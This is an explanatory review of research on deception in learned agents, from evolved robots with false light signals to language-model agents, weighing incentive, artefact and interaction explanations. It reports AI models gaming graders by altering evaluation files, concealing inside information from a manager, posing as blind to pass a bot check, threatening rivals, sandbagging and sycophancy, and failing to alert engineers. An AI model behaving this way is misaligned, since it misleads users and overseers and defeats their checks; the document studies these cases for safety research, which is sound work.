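# Deception in learned multi-agent and cybersecurity agents: whether it emerges, how, and what the evidence shows

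## What it means for a learned agent to deceive

A learned agent deceives when it gains by causing another party to believe something false, using behaviour it acquired through training or selection rather than behaviour a programmer wrote. The agent may be a simulated robot, a network defence program, or a language-model system that acts with little supervision. Researchers disagree about whether "deception" is the right word when there is no mind behind the behaviour, and about how much of the behaviour results from the design of their experiments.

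*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) gives a simple case of deception. Simulated robots searched a three-metre-square arena for food and had to avoid a poison source that looked the same from a distance. Each robot could switch on a blue light that the others saw. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they evolved over 500 generations to light up far from the food. In 17 of the 20 repetitions, other robots still tended to approach the light, so it worked as a sign of food where there was none.

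Nobody programmed the blue light to signal food. In the researchers' tentative explanation, robots in the first generations flashed at random. As robots got better at finding food and staying beside it, their combined light made the food the bluest spot in the arena, and robots that steered towards blue found it sooner. Only eight of the ten robots in a group could feed at once, so a robot that flashed elsewhere reduced competition by drawing others away from the food.

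### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a system that selects actions in pursuit of an objective. Under the functional definition of agency in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), the system must be able to generate actions towards a goal and represent how actions lead to outcomes, but it need not be conscious. An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. In learned agents, the policy is usually a neural network, which uses adjustable numbers called weights to convert inputs into outputs.

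The robot's policy is a network with only 30 weights, which connect ten inputs to three outputs. Every 50 milliseconds, the network adds up the weighted inputs to compute each output. Two outputs drive the robot's tracks, and the third turns on the blue light if it is above zero. The robot's only memory is a quickly fading trace of the last food or poison it touched.

A reward is a number used in training to measure how well an agent has done. Floreano and colleagues gave a robot one point for every 50-millisecond cycle it spent on the food and subtracted one for every cycle on the poison. The light did not directly change the score. After each generation, they made the next one from copies of the weights of the best 200 robots out of 1,000, with random mutations and some mixing between pairs. The robots did not learn during their lives, so all the improvement happened between generations.

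In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives reward, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at once, so each adapts to the others as they adapt to it. Agents have the most opportunity to deceive in mixed-motive settings, where they gain from cooperating but also have conflicting interests. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to steer other agents in such a setting: changing their rewards or changing what they observe. False signals work in the second way.

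A language-model agent, by contrast, is built around a model that has already learned to continue text by training on an enormous amount of human writing. A surrounding program gives the model a goal in words, a summary of recent events and a list of permitted actions, then carries out the action the model writes. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of the language model Llama 3.2 play a text version of *Among Us*, a game in which a few hidden impostors try to kill the other players, the crewmates, without being found out. Each copy received its secret role, a description of the room and a menu of moves, and returned a condensed memory, a passage of reasoning and an action.

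A language model agent's weights normally stay fixed during play. The evolved robot began with random weights and no signals, whereas the language model has already been trained on human text that contains many excuses, bluffs and alibis. If it makes a false statement in its first game, it cannot have learned to do so from the game.

### Functional and intentional definitions

*Deception in Social Learning* (2021) defines deception in learning agents as "false communication that tends to benefit the communicator", a definition it takes from Bond and Robinson (1988). Biologists needed a definition that would cover animals nobody thinks are planning to deceive, such as *Photuris* fireflies, which copy the mating flashes of females of another genus and eat the males that come. The definition is functional because it concerns what the signal does and who gains.

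The word "false" needs some care when the signal is a lamp. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, set out a measure from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The information that a message m carries about a state of the world q is

I(m, q) = log2( P(q | m) / P(q) ),

that is, how far the message moves the probability of the state. A message misinforms if it raises the probability of a state that does not obtain, or lowers the probability of the one that does. Suppose that food lies in one of four quarters of the arena, and that over many trials a light in a quarter goes with food half the time. The light then raises the probability of food from 1/4 to 1/2, which is one bit. A robot that flashes in an empty quarter moves its neighbours by the same bit in the wrong direction. On Skyrms's account this is deception if such signals systematically benefit the sender and cost the receiver.

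The measure also shows why false signals become less effective as they become more common. If robots flashed in empty quarters often enough, the probability of food given a light would fall back to 1/4. The light would then carry no information, and following it would no longer help robots find food. Floreano and colleagues found that attraction to blue light did decline over the last 200 generations.

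The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* gives the usual reason for requiring that deception benefit the deceiver, which is that otherwise any signal that happened to mislead would count. The requirement limits deception to signals that some process has optimised for misleading. "Reward" in this argument means only that what gets rewarded happens more often. Artiga and Paternotte reject the benefit requirement because people tell white lies that help the listener, and sometimes lies that cost the teller. They replace it with a requirement about history: a trait is deceptive if it exists because it misinformed others or kept information from them, and if it does so now. They concede that they found no real case in nature of deception that harms the deceiver, and rely on invented ones.

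The two versions agree about the evolved robot but can disagree about its first-generation ancestor, whose random flash might also have drawn a rival away from the food. Considered on its own, that flash would have misled the rival and benefited the ancestor. But it had not been selected for misleading, so on Artiga and Paternotte's account it was an accident.

Philosophers writing about people have mostly required more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Many philosophers reserve "mislead" for cases that may be unintentional. A robot with 30 weights doesn't know or believe that the belief it causes is false, so by this standard it at most misleads.

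An intermediate position keeps intention but infers it from behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates a definition by Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed it to be false. It intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing a policy, so that it would accept some other policy if the outcome were certain anyway. It deceives another agent if it intentionally causes that agent's decision and that agent holds a false belief that the deceiver does not share.

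Their example is a small war game. A signaller is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and a rival sees this move before choosing whether to attack. The rival does well only if it attacks a weak signaller or leaves a strong one alone. The signaller earns 2 for escaping attack and 1 for the move that suits its type, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the rival attacks only after a retreat. A weak signaller bluffs because it earns 2 by defending and only 1 by retreating honestly. The rival doesn't attack a defender because nine in ten defenders are strong.

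The bluff meets all three conditions. The rival holds a false belief, because it acts as it would if it saw a strong opponent and would have attacked if it saw a weak one. The signaller intends to avoid an attack, because if peace were guaranteed it would switch to the honest policy and collect the extra point. The last condition holds in a slightly odd way, because the signaller defends whatever its type and so, by the behavioural test, has no belief about its own strength.

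Whether the robot passes the same test depends on what counts as the agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A finished robot fails because its weights are fixed, so it would go on flashing exactly as before even if its neighbours could no longer see blue light.

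The breeding process does adapt. A follow-up study, *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), found that robots evolved to light up less near food, and that selection for dimming was stronger when other robots responded more to the light. The correlation was weak, reaching significance in 11 of the 20 populations, but the behavioural test requires this kind of dependence. Anything like intent here would belong to selection over many generations, not to the individual robot. A similar question arises for any network with weights frozen before use.

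The review *After 150 years of watching* reasonably concludes from the Floreano robots that functionally deceptive behaviour may appear at low levels of complexity, so comparisons between species or machines should focus on how complex the deception is and how well it transfers across contexts. The functional sense is also the easiest to measure directly, since experimenters can record who went the wrong way and who gained. Deception here therefore means behaviour that benefits one party by causing another to hold a false belief, where "belief" means only what the other party acts on.

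### Lies, concealment and honest error

Lying is narrower than deceiving. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to lie is to tell another person something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. A statement needs language or some other agreed convention, so the robot's lamp cannot lie. Because it is hard to establish what a language-model agent believes, a workable substitute is to say that it lies when it makes a statement that its own information contradicts, intending the statement to be believed. An investigator can often check this against the agent's log. For example, if the log shows that an impostor was in the storage room, the impostor is lying when it tries to win the meeting's trust by saying it was never there.

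True statements can also deceive. In an example from the encyclopedia, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She truthfully answers that he has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. Milkowski and Weninger sorted their agents' deceptive talk into falsification, concealment and equivocation (vague or hedged remarks), and found mostly equivocation and few outright falsehoods. Counting only false sentences would have missed most of the deception. Actions can deceive without words, as when a householder packs a suitcase in view of a thief or a defender fills a network with fake machines.

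Definitions of deception differ on whether concealment counts. *Deception in Social Learning* cites Whaley's older distinction between hiding reality and deliberately transmitting false information. The robots in Mitri and colleagues' experiment did the former. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up beside the food, which left the others less informed. Artiga and Paternotte would call a trait deceptive if it evolved to withhold information. Under a definition that requires a false belief, silence counts only when the other party draws a wrong conclusion from it.

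Misinformation is false information that an agent passes on, whether or not it has reason to think the information is false. A monkey that mistakes a shadow for a predator and gives the alarm misinforms its troop without deceiving it. The distinction matters more in large groups. If one agent lies about a result and ten others repeat the claim in good faith, the message log will contain eleven false messages, but only the first is deceptive.

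### From supplied to emergent deception

An agent's deception in an experiment may be supplied or emergent. It is supplied if the designers built it in as an instruction, a role, an action or a reward. It is emergent if it appeared through learning or interaction and no designer rewarded, prompted or scripted it. There are degrees between the two, and different degrees call for different evidence.

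| Rung | What the designers put in | What an experiment must show |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | The deceptive act itself, as code or as an instruction to mislead | That the act fools its target; this is no evidence of learning |
| Given as an action | A ready-made deceptive move on the agent's menu, such as placing a decoy | That a trained agent picks the move more often than an untrained one, at moments when it helps |
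| Rewarded | A score that rises with another party's mistake, or a role that wins by fooling others | That the agent builds the deception out of neutral moves, and drops it when that incentive goes |
| Permitted | An open channel and a conflict of interest, with a score for the task alone | That false signals grow from a neutral start, mislead receivers and help the sender, compared with a control that has no channel |
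| Merely possible | Nothing that favours deception, and an honest route to the goal | The same as for "permitted", with prompts, rewards and training open to inspection and no push towards deceit in any of them |

Scripted, given and rewarded deception count as supplied, and the last two rungs count as emergent. This classification doesn't depend on whether the designers wanted the deception. For example, a carelessly written score can reward deceit that its designer never intended, and that deceit still counts as supplied.

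Most disputes concern the line between "rewarded" and "permitted" deception. Deception counts as rewarded when another party's mistake is part of what is scored. Showing that it raised the reward is not enough, since any behaviour that learning preserves has usually done so somehow. In a second game by Sahbane and colleagues, a signaller sees a number and a rival bets on it. Deception is rewarded in this game because, in one round out of ten, the signaller earns more if the rival bets on a particular wrong number. The war game lies close to the line because it gives points for escaping attack, which a strong signaller can do honestly but a weak one can do only by bluffing. The Floreano robots earned points only for food, so their deception counts as "permitted".

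The robot experiment meets most of the requirements for that rung. The weights started out random, and groups of unrelated, individually selected robots did worse with working lights than in a control condition where the researchers disabled them. The evidence that the sender gains is weaker, because the researchers infer it from the crowding at the food. They designed the arena to produce that crowding so that communication would have a drawback. Li and colleagues write that the robots "spontaneously" developed deceptive strategies. That is accurate for the signals, but the rivalry behind them was part of the experiment's design.

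Another test is to cut the link between signal and receiver while the agent learns. When Sahbane and colleagues did this in the war game, the signaller learned the honest policy, which shows that it had learned to bluff because its signals influenced the rival. In the betting game, the signaller had nothing to learn once the link was cut, because it could earn reward only by influencing the rival. The test therefore works only when an agent has another source of reward.

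Language-model agents are the hardest to place. In Milkowski and Weninger's game, impostors had the objective of killing crewmates and avoiding detection, and the paper itself describes them as having to deceive to survive. The role therefore called for deception, although the paper presents it as arising from goal-driven interaction and not from explicit instruction. The study can show only what form the deception took. To reach the upper rungs, an experimenter would have to run the same model on the same task with and without the conflict of interest, under a prompt that assigns it no role. Even then, a positive result would show that the situation brought out the deception, but not how much of it the model had already learned from human text.

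## Three views on why learned agents deceive

Researchers explain deceptive behaviour in learned agents in three main ways. On the incentive view, training produces deception wherever deception earns more reward than honesty. On the artefact view, many reported cases result from tests that steer agents towards deception, loose use of the term, and unjustified claims about what a system intended. On the interaction view, deception often arises from the interaction between agents, so developers who test each agent alone will miss it.

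### The incentive view

In the essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio traces deception to how developers train language models. He wrote it after a series of incidents, including one in July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The people who wrote a language model's training text were pursuing goals, so the patterns the model learns to reproduce reflect those goals. Developers then train the model by trial and error, rewarding it for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, for completing tasks with software tools, and for responses that human raters approve of. Approval is the least reliable of these rewards because raters can be flattered, deceived or denied information. Bengio gives the everyday example of sycophancy, in which text that tells people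 what they want to hear often scores better than text that is true.

A small invented case shows how the incentive works. Suppose an agent has failed at a task and must report back. A rater gives 0 points for admitting the failure, 1 for a false claim of success that the rater believes, and −1 for a false claim that the rater catches. If raters catch a fraction d of false claims, a false claim earns on average

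(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−1) = 1 − 2d.

The average score for a false claim is above zero whenever raters catch fewer than half of them, and training would then make false claims more common. Designers could make false claims less rewarding by checking more carefully, or they could reward honest admissions. If an honest admission earned half a point, a false claim would score higher on average only when raters caught fewer than a quarter of them.

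The calculation shows which behaviour earns more reward, but training can strengthen only behaviour that the agent tries. A language model has learned excuses and bluffs from human text, so it is much more likely to try a convincing false report than a network that starts from random weights.

Bengio claims that a system trained by trial and error goes on behaving as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded. He doesn't claim that it wants to deceive, and says it "seeks" a goal only in the way a plant seeks sunlight. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding actions that achieve their goals, so he thinks such misbehaviour could become more severe as capabilities grow.

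The same reasoning applies to cheating on tests. According to TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), an Italian summary of the essay, Bengio invokes Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being reliable once it becomes a target. His example is the Hugging Face incident, in which agents found ways to alter the files or programs used to judge whether they had succeeded. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, also blames imperfect targets, such as user approval and benchmark scores. He recommends metrics that are harder to game and models confined to narrow domains, whereas Bengio wants to change the principles developers use to train the most advanced models.

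Bengio presents his essay as a set of hypotheses about causes. In *رفض الاستسلام الأعمى لأنظمة ذكاء اصطناعي مستقلة* (2026), written in Arabic in October, he went further and called misaligned goals an inevitable result of reinforcement learning. The incidents are consistent with that claim but can't support it alone, because they don't show what the same models would have done under different rewards.

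### The artefact view

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that the evidence is too weak to say whether current AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. They compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

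Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in several well-known AI results. In one, GPT-4 supposedly decided to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and posed as a blind person to get help with a test designed to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

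Other studies lacked a control to rule out a more ordinary explanation. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did so. That result is equally good evidence that models follow instructions. In another experiment, a model playing a company's assistant failed to tell auditors about a request to post favourable comments about the firm. The experimenters called this spontaneous deception, but the model may not have classed the request as unethical.

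The wording of a scenario can also make ordinary behaviour look sinister. If researchers tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, it may waver between the two instructions. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model told to recommend one dessert, but told that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anyone.

They also reserve the word "deception" for an agent that misleads another while privately representing the truth accurately, which is stricter than the functional definition. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what the word means, and evidence that other agents went the wrong way wouldn't settle that part.

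The artefact view has more difficulty explaining an experiment in which a model managed a share portfolio. The model received an insider tip and came under pressure to improve results. When its manager later asked about its trading, it sometimes hid the tip, although nobody had told it to lie, and wrote in its reasoning that it could not admit to using inside information. Summerfield and colleagues respond that written reasoning only partly reflects how a model reaches its answer, and that the experimenters themselves presented the case as an existence proof. This is a fair objection to estimating how often such lies occur, but a much weaker argument that the lie itself was not deceptive.

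Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) set out the artefact view in *Position*. They point out that the same deceptive-looking output could come from following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, applying a learned habit such as "finish the task", or pursuing a real internal goal. Two benchmarks, MASK and DeceptionBench, measure deception through role-play, which makes deception hard to separate from obedience. They audited DeceptionBench and found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to judge whether an answer was true. Its creators had reported 97.1% agreement with human judges, so high agreement did not guarantee a sound test.

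Without dismissing the findings, Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to match the evidence to the claim, since showing that a model produced a misleading answer takes less evidence than showing which internal process caused it. The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* is similarly cautious about strategic deception. Of seven studies, it rates four as weakly plausible evidence, two as speculative and one as weak evidence against. In most of the studies, researchers prompted or strongly guided the behaviour they reported.

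Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, raised a related objection about blame in an exchange with Bengio, reported in The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* (2026). She argued that a system's deceptive behaviour is evidence about its developer's testing and safeguards, and does not reveal a will in the software. Her view is compatible with Bengio's later essay, in which he disclaims human-like intent and holds developers accountable for how they train their models.

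### The interaction view

William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, argues for looking at groups of agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), he argues that safety properties often fail to "compose", meaning that a group may lack a desirable property that every member has, or have a dangerous one that no member has. He cites *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), in which Hammond and colleagues warned that groups could develop goals that no individual agent holds.

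Suppose one agent tests a program only on small files and notes this limit at the end of a long log. A second agent reads only the top of the log and reports that all the tests passed. A third tells the customer that the program works. The customer now believes something false, although each agent's statement matched what that agent had read. If the whole group is rewarded when the customer is satisfied, training could preserve this careless way of passing on results because it misleads customers.

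Anderson's clearest real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers used the company's model Claude. They had Claude split the work into subtasks that looked harmless, then passed these to other copies of Claude. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the harm in the separate subtasks. The case supports Anderson's point about testing agents one at a time, but it does not show deception without a deceiver, because the hackers divided the work deliberately.

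Agents may also pick up bad behaviour from one another. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent's written reasoning cited its peers' actions as grounds for continuing the attack. But Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the shared message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The group may therefore have attracted misbehaving agents rather than corrupted well-behaved ones. Bengio's October article treats the fact that none of the 1,200 agents alerted human engineers as a sign of misaligned goals. Anderson's point weakens that inference, because agents already looking for a way to cheat would be the least likely to raise an alarm.

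Training agents together could give them further incentives to deceive. If developers divide a reward according to how much each agent appears to have contributed, agents could gain by claiming credit for others' work. Competition may have worse effects. After Anthropic introduced training to help Claude resist hostile agents, Claude lied to and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between AI-run businesses. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the combination of that training and business-specific training. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training for Claude Opus 4.8. This also supports the incentive view, because changing the training removed behaviour that had appeared among competitors.

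Anderson concedes that a test of one agent might, in theory, bring out the same bad behaviour, for instance if the experimenter showed it messages like those it would receive in a group. But he objects that such a test cannot show how a whole group would develop. He also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved more unethically than the same model acting alone. That finding is useful evidence of a group effect, but unethical behaviour includes more than deception.

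### Where the views are compatible

All three views could be right about the same agent. Training might have taught it to make false claims that raters rarely catch. A leading prompt might then make it deceive more often in the laboratory than in ordinary use, and messages from other agents might raise the rate further. An experimenter could separate these effects by running the same model alone and in a group, under leading and neutral prompts, with and without a reward that favours false claims.

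The incentive and artefact views also agree on some theory. Summerfield and colleagues accept that badly specified rewards lead to unwanted behaviour and that models can learn deceptive strategies from human text, but they dispute whether existing experiments have shown this. They also praise the formal definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), which Sahbane and colleagues used as a behavioural test in their war game.

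*Scheming in the wild* (2026) likewise accepts many of the criticisms of contrived experiments but still finds the behaviour concerning. It recommends separating whether an agent can deceive (capability) from whether it tends to (propensity). An experiment that instructs an agent to lie can show only capability, so the paper examines incidents outside the laboratory.

### The questions in dispute

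The disagreements that remain concern six questions that experiments or investigations could help to answer.

1. Does reward alone suffice? The incentive view predicts that false signals can develop from a neutral start when they pay. If they appear only in models that have already learned from human text, reward may be selecting a familiar behaviour rather than creating a new one.

2. Is the deception learned or supplied? Bengio's example of raters who reward whatever they approve of is awkward here, because raters who believe a falsehood reward it by accident. Much of the deception he describes would then count as supplied, even though the agent learned it.

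3. Does it occur unprompted? Holders of the artefact view expect much of the reported deception to disappear when experimenters remove roles, pressure and hints. The incentive view predicts that it will persist as long as deception still pays.

4. Does competition increase it? Rivalry gives agents more reason to mislead one another, but it may also make them more suspicious and false claims less profitable. A fair test has to change the degree of competition without also changing the instructions.

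5. Can a group produce it without a deceptive member? The answer depends partly on whether a false belief that benefits the group is enough, or whether some agent must have known the truth. It also requires evidence that the effect disappears when the same agents work separately.

6. Has it happened in practice? Security incidents avoid some of the artificiality of role-play, but several of them began inside tests. Investigators have to establish who held a false belief, how the agents caused it and what they gained, since an agent can break into a computer without deceiving anyone.

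## Does reward alone teach agents to send false signals?

Agents that start from random weights have no human text to imitate, so they can only learn to send false signals through reward or selection during the experiment. Researchers have tested this in simulated robots bred over hundreds of generations and in reinforcement learners that exchange messages. False signals appear mostly where agents compete and receivers already have a reason to listen.

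### When a false signal pays

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot finds a patch of food. It gets 10 units if it feeds alone, but if a second robot joins it, each gets 8. The finder can signal honestly, stay silent or signal that the food is somewhere else. The second robot always comes after an honest signal. It comes with probability 0.3 after silence, because it may find the patch by chance, and with probability 0.1 after a false signal.

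| Finder's signal | Chance that the second robot comes | Finder's average | Second robot's average | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| None | 0.3 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 11.8 |
| False | 0.1 | 9.8 | 0.8 | 10.6 |

If p is the chance that the second robot comes, the finder averages 10 − 2p units of food and the team 10 + 6p. Training therefore favours the false signal if it rewards the finder for its own food, and the honest signal if it rewards the team's total. Silence earns the finder 1.4 units more than an honest signal, and a false signal adds only another 0.4. If the energy or feeding time spent on a false signal reduced the finder's return by more than 0.4 units, it would do best to stay silent.

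Rewards can also fall between these extremes. Suppose the finder's score includes a fraction r of whatever the second robot eats. Its average score is then

10 − 2p + 8rp,

which rises with p when r is above 1/4. Biologists know this condition as Hamilton's rule: helping a relative pays when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost to the helper. Here the benefit is 8 and the cost is 2. An identical copy (r = 1) should signal honestly, and a stranger (r = 0) should not.

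### When the receiver learns too

The second robot would in turn learn to ignore signals, because following false ones earns it 0.8 units on average and ignoring all signals would earn it 2.4. Once it ignores them, the finder gets 9.4 units whether it sends a false signal, an honest signal or none, so reward no longer favours the false one. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the reinforcement learning counterpart as a channel the agents ignore.

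A signal that is always false can also reveal the truth. If there were only two patches and the finder always pointed to the wrong one, the second robot could learn to go to the other. False signals mislead receivers only while enough signals are true to make following them worthwhile, or while the receivers haven't yet adapted to the false ones.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a sender that learns by trial and error and a receiver that knows the sender's current policy at every step and makes the best response to it. The sender sees a number x between 0 and 1 and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action y. The receiver's reward is −(y − x)², so it wants y to equal x. The sender's reward is −(y − x − b)², so it wants y to equal x + b, where b is its bias. The sender keeps a running estimate of the reward from each message for each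 value of x.

Suppose b is 0.1 and the possible values of x are 0.05 apart. If the sender is honest and the receiver believes it, the sender's loss is 0.1², or 0.01. If the sender instead sends the message for the next value up, the action moves closer to the one it wants and the loss falls to 0.0025. Reward therefore favours exaggeration. But the receiver then reads the message as meaning a lower value, which removes the gain, and the sender has to exaggerate again.

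Calvano and colleagues show that this process has no stable outcome when the sender is biased. In their simulations, the sender used a single message for all values above a threshold and kept inflating its reports of values below it. The reports still stayed highly informative, and both sides earned more than in the best equilibrium of the standard model. Reward led the sender to exaggerate, but the receiver wasn't deceived because it was assumed to always know how to read the latest messages. The result depends on that assumption, and few real receivers would meet it.

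The sender could learn to exaggerate even when its goal matched the receiver's. It occasionally sent random messages to explore, so the receiver responded to extreme messages with actions nearer the middle. The sender then overstated extreme values to compensate. In 1,000 simulated runs that began with meaningless messages, the pair still achieved 98% to 99.5% of the benefit of full information. A literally false message is therefore weak evidence of deception unless the experimenter also checks how the receiver interprets it.

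When both agents learn from scratch, they often fail to develop signals at all. In *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, one agent can send X, Y or nothing to report which of two states it is in. Until the agents settle on meanings, the listener can only guess, and the speaker learns that messages are not worth sending. Conflicting interests make this worse. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) trained pairs of agents on simple games with a message channel. The agents failed to learn to communicate under every fixed set of payoffs, but they began to use the channel when the payoffs changed at random each round and their interests partly overlapped.

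*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) found a similar division. Non-binding messages that agents could send without penalty helped those that valued each other's rewards, but not self-interested ones. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) cites further negative results for self-interested agents. But communication doesn't always fail. Calvano and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which two learners passed on substantial information. Still, an agent that learns from reward alone in a competitive setting may end up with a channel that no agent uses, and it can't learn to deceive unless receivers already respond to its messages.

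### Evolved robots

The deceptive robots described earlier came from one of four treatments. Floreano and colleagues put either cloned or unrelated robots into groups of ten and bred the next generation from either the best individuals or the best groups. Cloning raises r in the worked example, and breeding from the best groups amounts to a team reward. For each treatment, they evolved 20 separate populations of 100 groups for 500 generations. They repeated everything with the lights disabled as a control.

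Working lights helped groups find food in every treatment except the one in which unrelated robots competed as individuals and signalled deceptively. Unrelated robots selected by group and clones selected as individuals both signalled usefully, so either a shared score or kinship was enough on its own.

Two kinds of honest signalling evolved among clones selected by group. In 12 populations, robots lit up near food and were drawn to blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near poison and were usually repelled by blue light. Signalling food worked better, with an average score of 259.6 against 197.0, but none of the poison-signalling populations switched in the last 200 generations because changing either the signal or the response alone would have disrupted communication. Honest signals were also weaker when robots had only one source of common interest. In populations that signalled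 poison, robots that were both clones and selected by group lit up 82.3% of the time on detecting it, compared with 18.3% for clones selected as individuals and 24.0% for unrelated robots selected by group.

*Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* reports a similar pattern in experimentally evolved bacteria that coordinate through chemical signals. Their signalling declined as relatedness fell.

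*Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* (2020) notes that a signal without a response, or a response without a signal, may bring no benefit, so selection can easily remove either one. This problem stops many learners from communicating, but the robots avoided it because the crowding round the food gave receivers a reason to follow blue light before any robot had evolved to signal.

Floreano and colleagues ran all 500 generations of evolution in a physics simulator. They then loaded evolved controllers into real robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had.

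Mitri and colleagues later examined the competitive treatment more closely, again evolving the robots in simulation. They ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by how much blue light each contained and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well this ranking predicted the direction of the food. In one experiment they forced robots to flash at random half the time, and robots grew steadily more attracted to the light. In the other they let flashing evolve, and the ranking's predictive value peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, fell until about generation 46 and levelled off above zero.

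The robots' lights still gave some information about where the food was, because selection against lighting up near it weakened as the lights became less informative. As robots dimmed their lights, the others responded less to blue light, so a robot that still lit up beside the food attracted fewer competitors. Random mutations then reintroduced light about as fast as selection removed it.

To check the role of mutation, Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold after generation 250. The robots then lit up near the food 8% of the time, down from 12%. The information their lights gave about the food's location did not fall, because the robots also became better foragers and more of them gathered there. The populations remained varied, and in the last ten generations 11.2% of robots still lit up more than half the time beside the food, while almost a third avoided blue light.

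The title of National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* overstates this second result. The robots at first flashed about half the time everywhere, then evolved to flash less, with the steepest drop near the food. If luring rivals elsewhere had been the main advantage, flashing away from the food should have held steady or risen. The robots mostly evolved to conceal the food, which fits the worked example, where silence brings most of the gain.

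This also matters for the 2007 result, since robots that turn off their lights near food will do most of their flashing far from it even if selection never favoured luring. The best evidence that the lights actively misled other robots is that groups did worse with working lights than with disabled ones. If the robots had only concealed food, they should have done about as well as the groups with disabled lights. However, the lights could also have lowered performance just by distracting the robots.

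### One selfish agent in a trained team

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) started with agents that had good reason to rely on one another. In their main task, six agents explored a 24-by-24 grid in which 40% of the cells were obstacles. An agent earned a point for entering a cell that no agent had visited. Each agent could observe only its surroundings and the cells it had visited, so sharing this information helped the team.

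A neural network in each agent converted the agent's observation into a list of numbers, which it sent to agents within range. The researchers did not specify what the numbers should mean. A second network combined the incoming messages, including some relayed through neighbours, and a third chose a move. The channel was differentiable, so the training algorithm could calculate how a small change in one agent's message would alter another agent's choice. Training strengthened actions that raised the whole team's rewards, and useful messages developed as a result.

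Blumenkamp and Prorok then froze the team's weights and replaced one member with an agent that learned only from its own reward. An ordinary policy gradient, the calculation that tells a learner how to adjust its weights, would consider only that agent's own actions. They used instead

g = E[ Σⱼ ∇ log πʲ(aʲ | z) · A ],

where πʲ(aʲ | z) is the probability that agent j takes the action it took, given what all the agents observed, and A measures how much better the selfish agent did than expected. The gradient ∇ covers only the selfish agent's weights. The sum over j runs over every agent, because the selfish agent's messages affect what its teammates do. The calculation therefore strengthens messages that lead teammates to act in ways that benefit the selfish agent.

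The reward has no term for falsehood, so this counts as deception that the designers permitted. But the selfish agent had unusual help from the algorithm, which could calculate exactly how the frozen teammates would respond. Learning to deceive would be harder for an agent that could only try messages and observe its own reward. Calvano and colleagues' sender learned to exaggerate under that limit, but in a much simpler game.

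To find out what the messages meant, the researchers trained a network, called an interpreter, to reconstruct an agent's observation from its message. They trained it on messages from cooperative agents. The reconstructed maps matched the areas that the cooperative agents had covered, but not the area that the selfish agent had covered. In a path-planning task with 16 agents, the selfish agent also sent false information about its goal.

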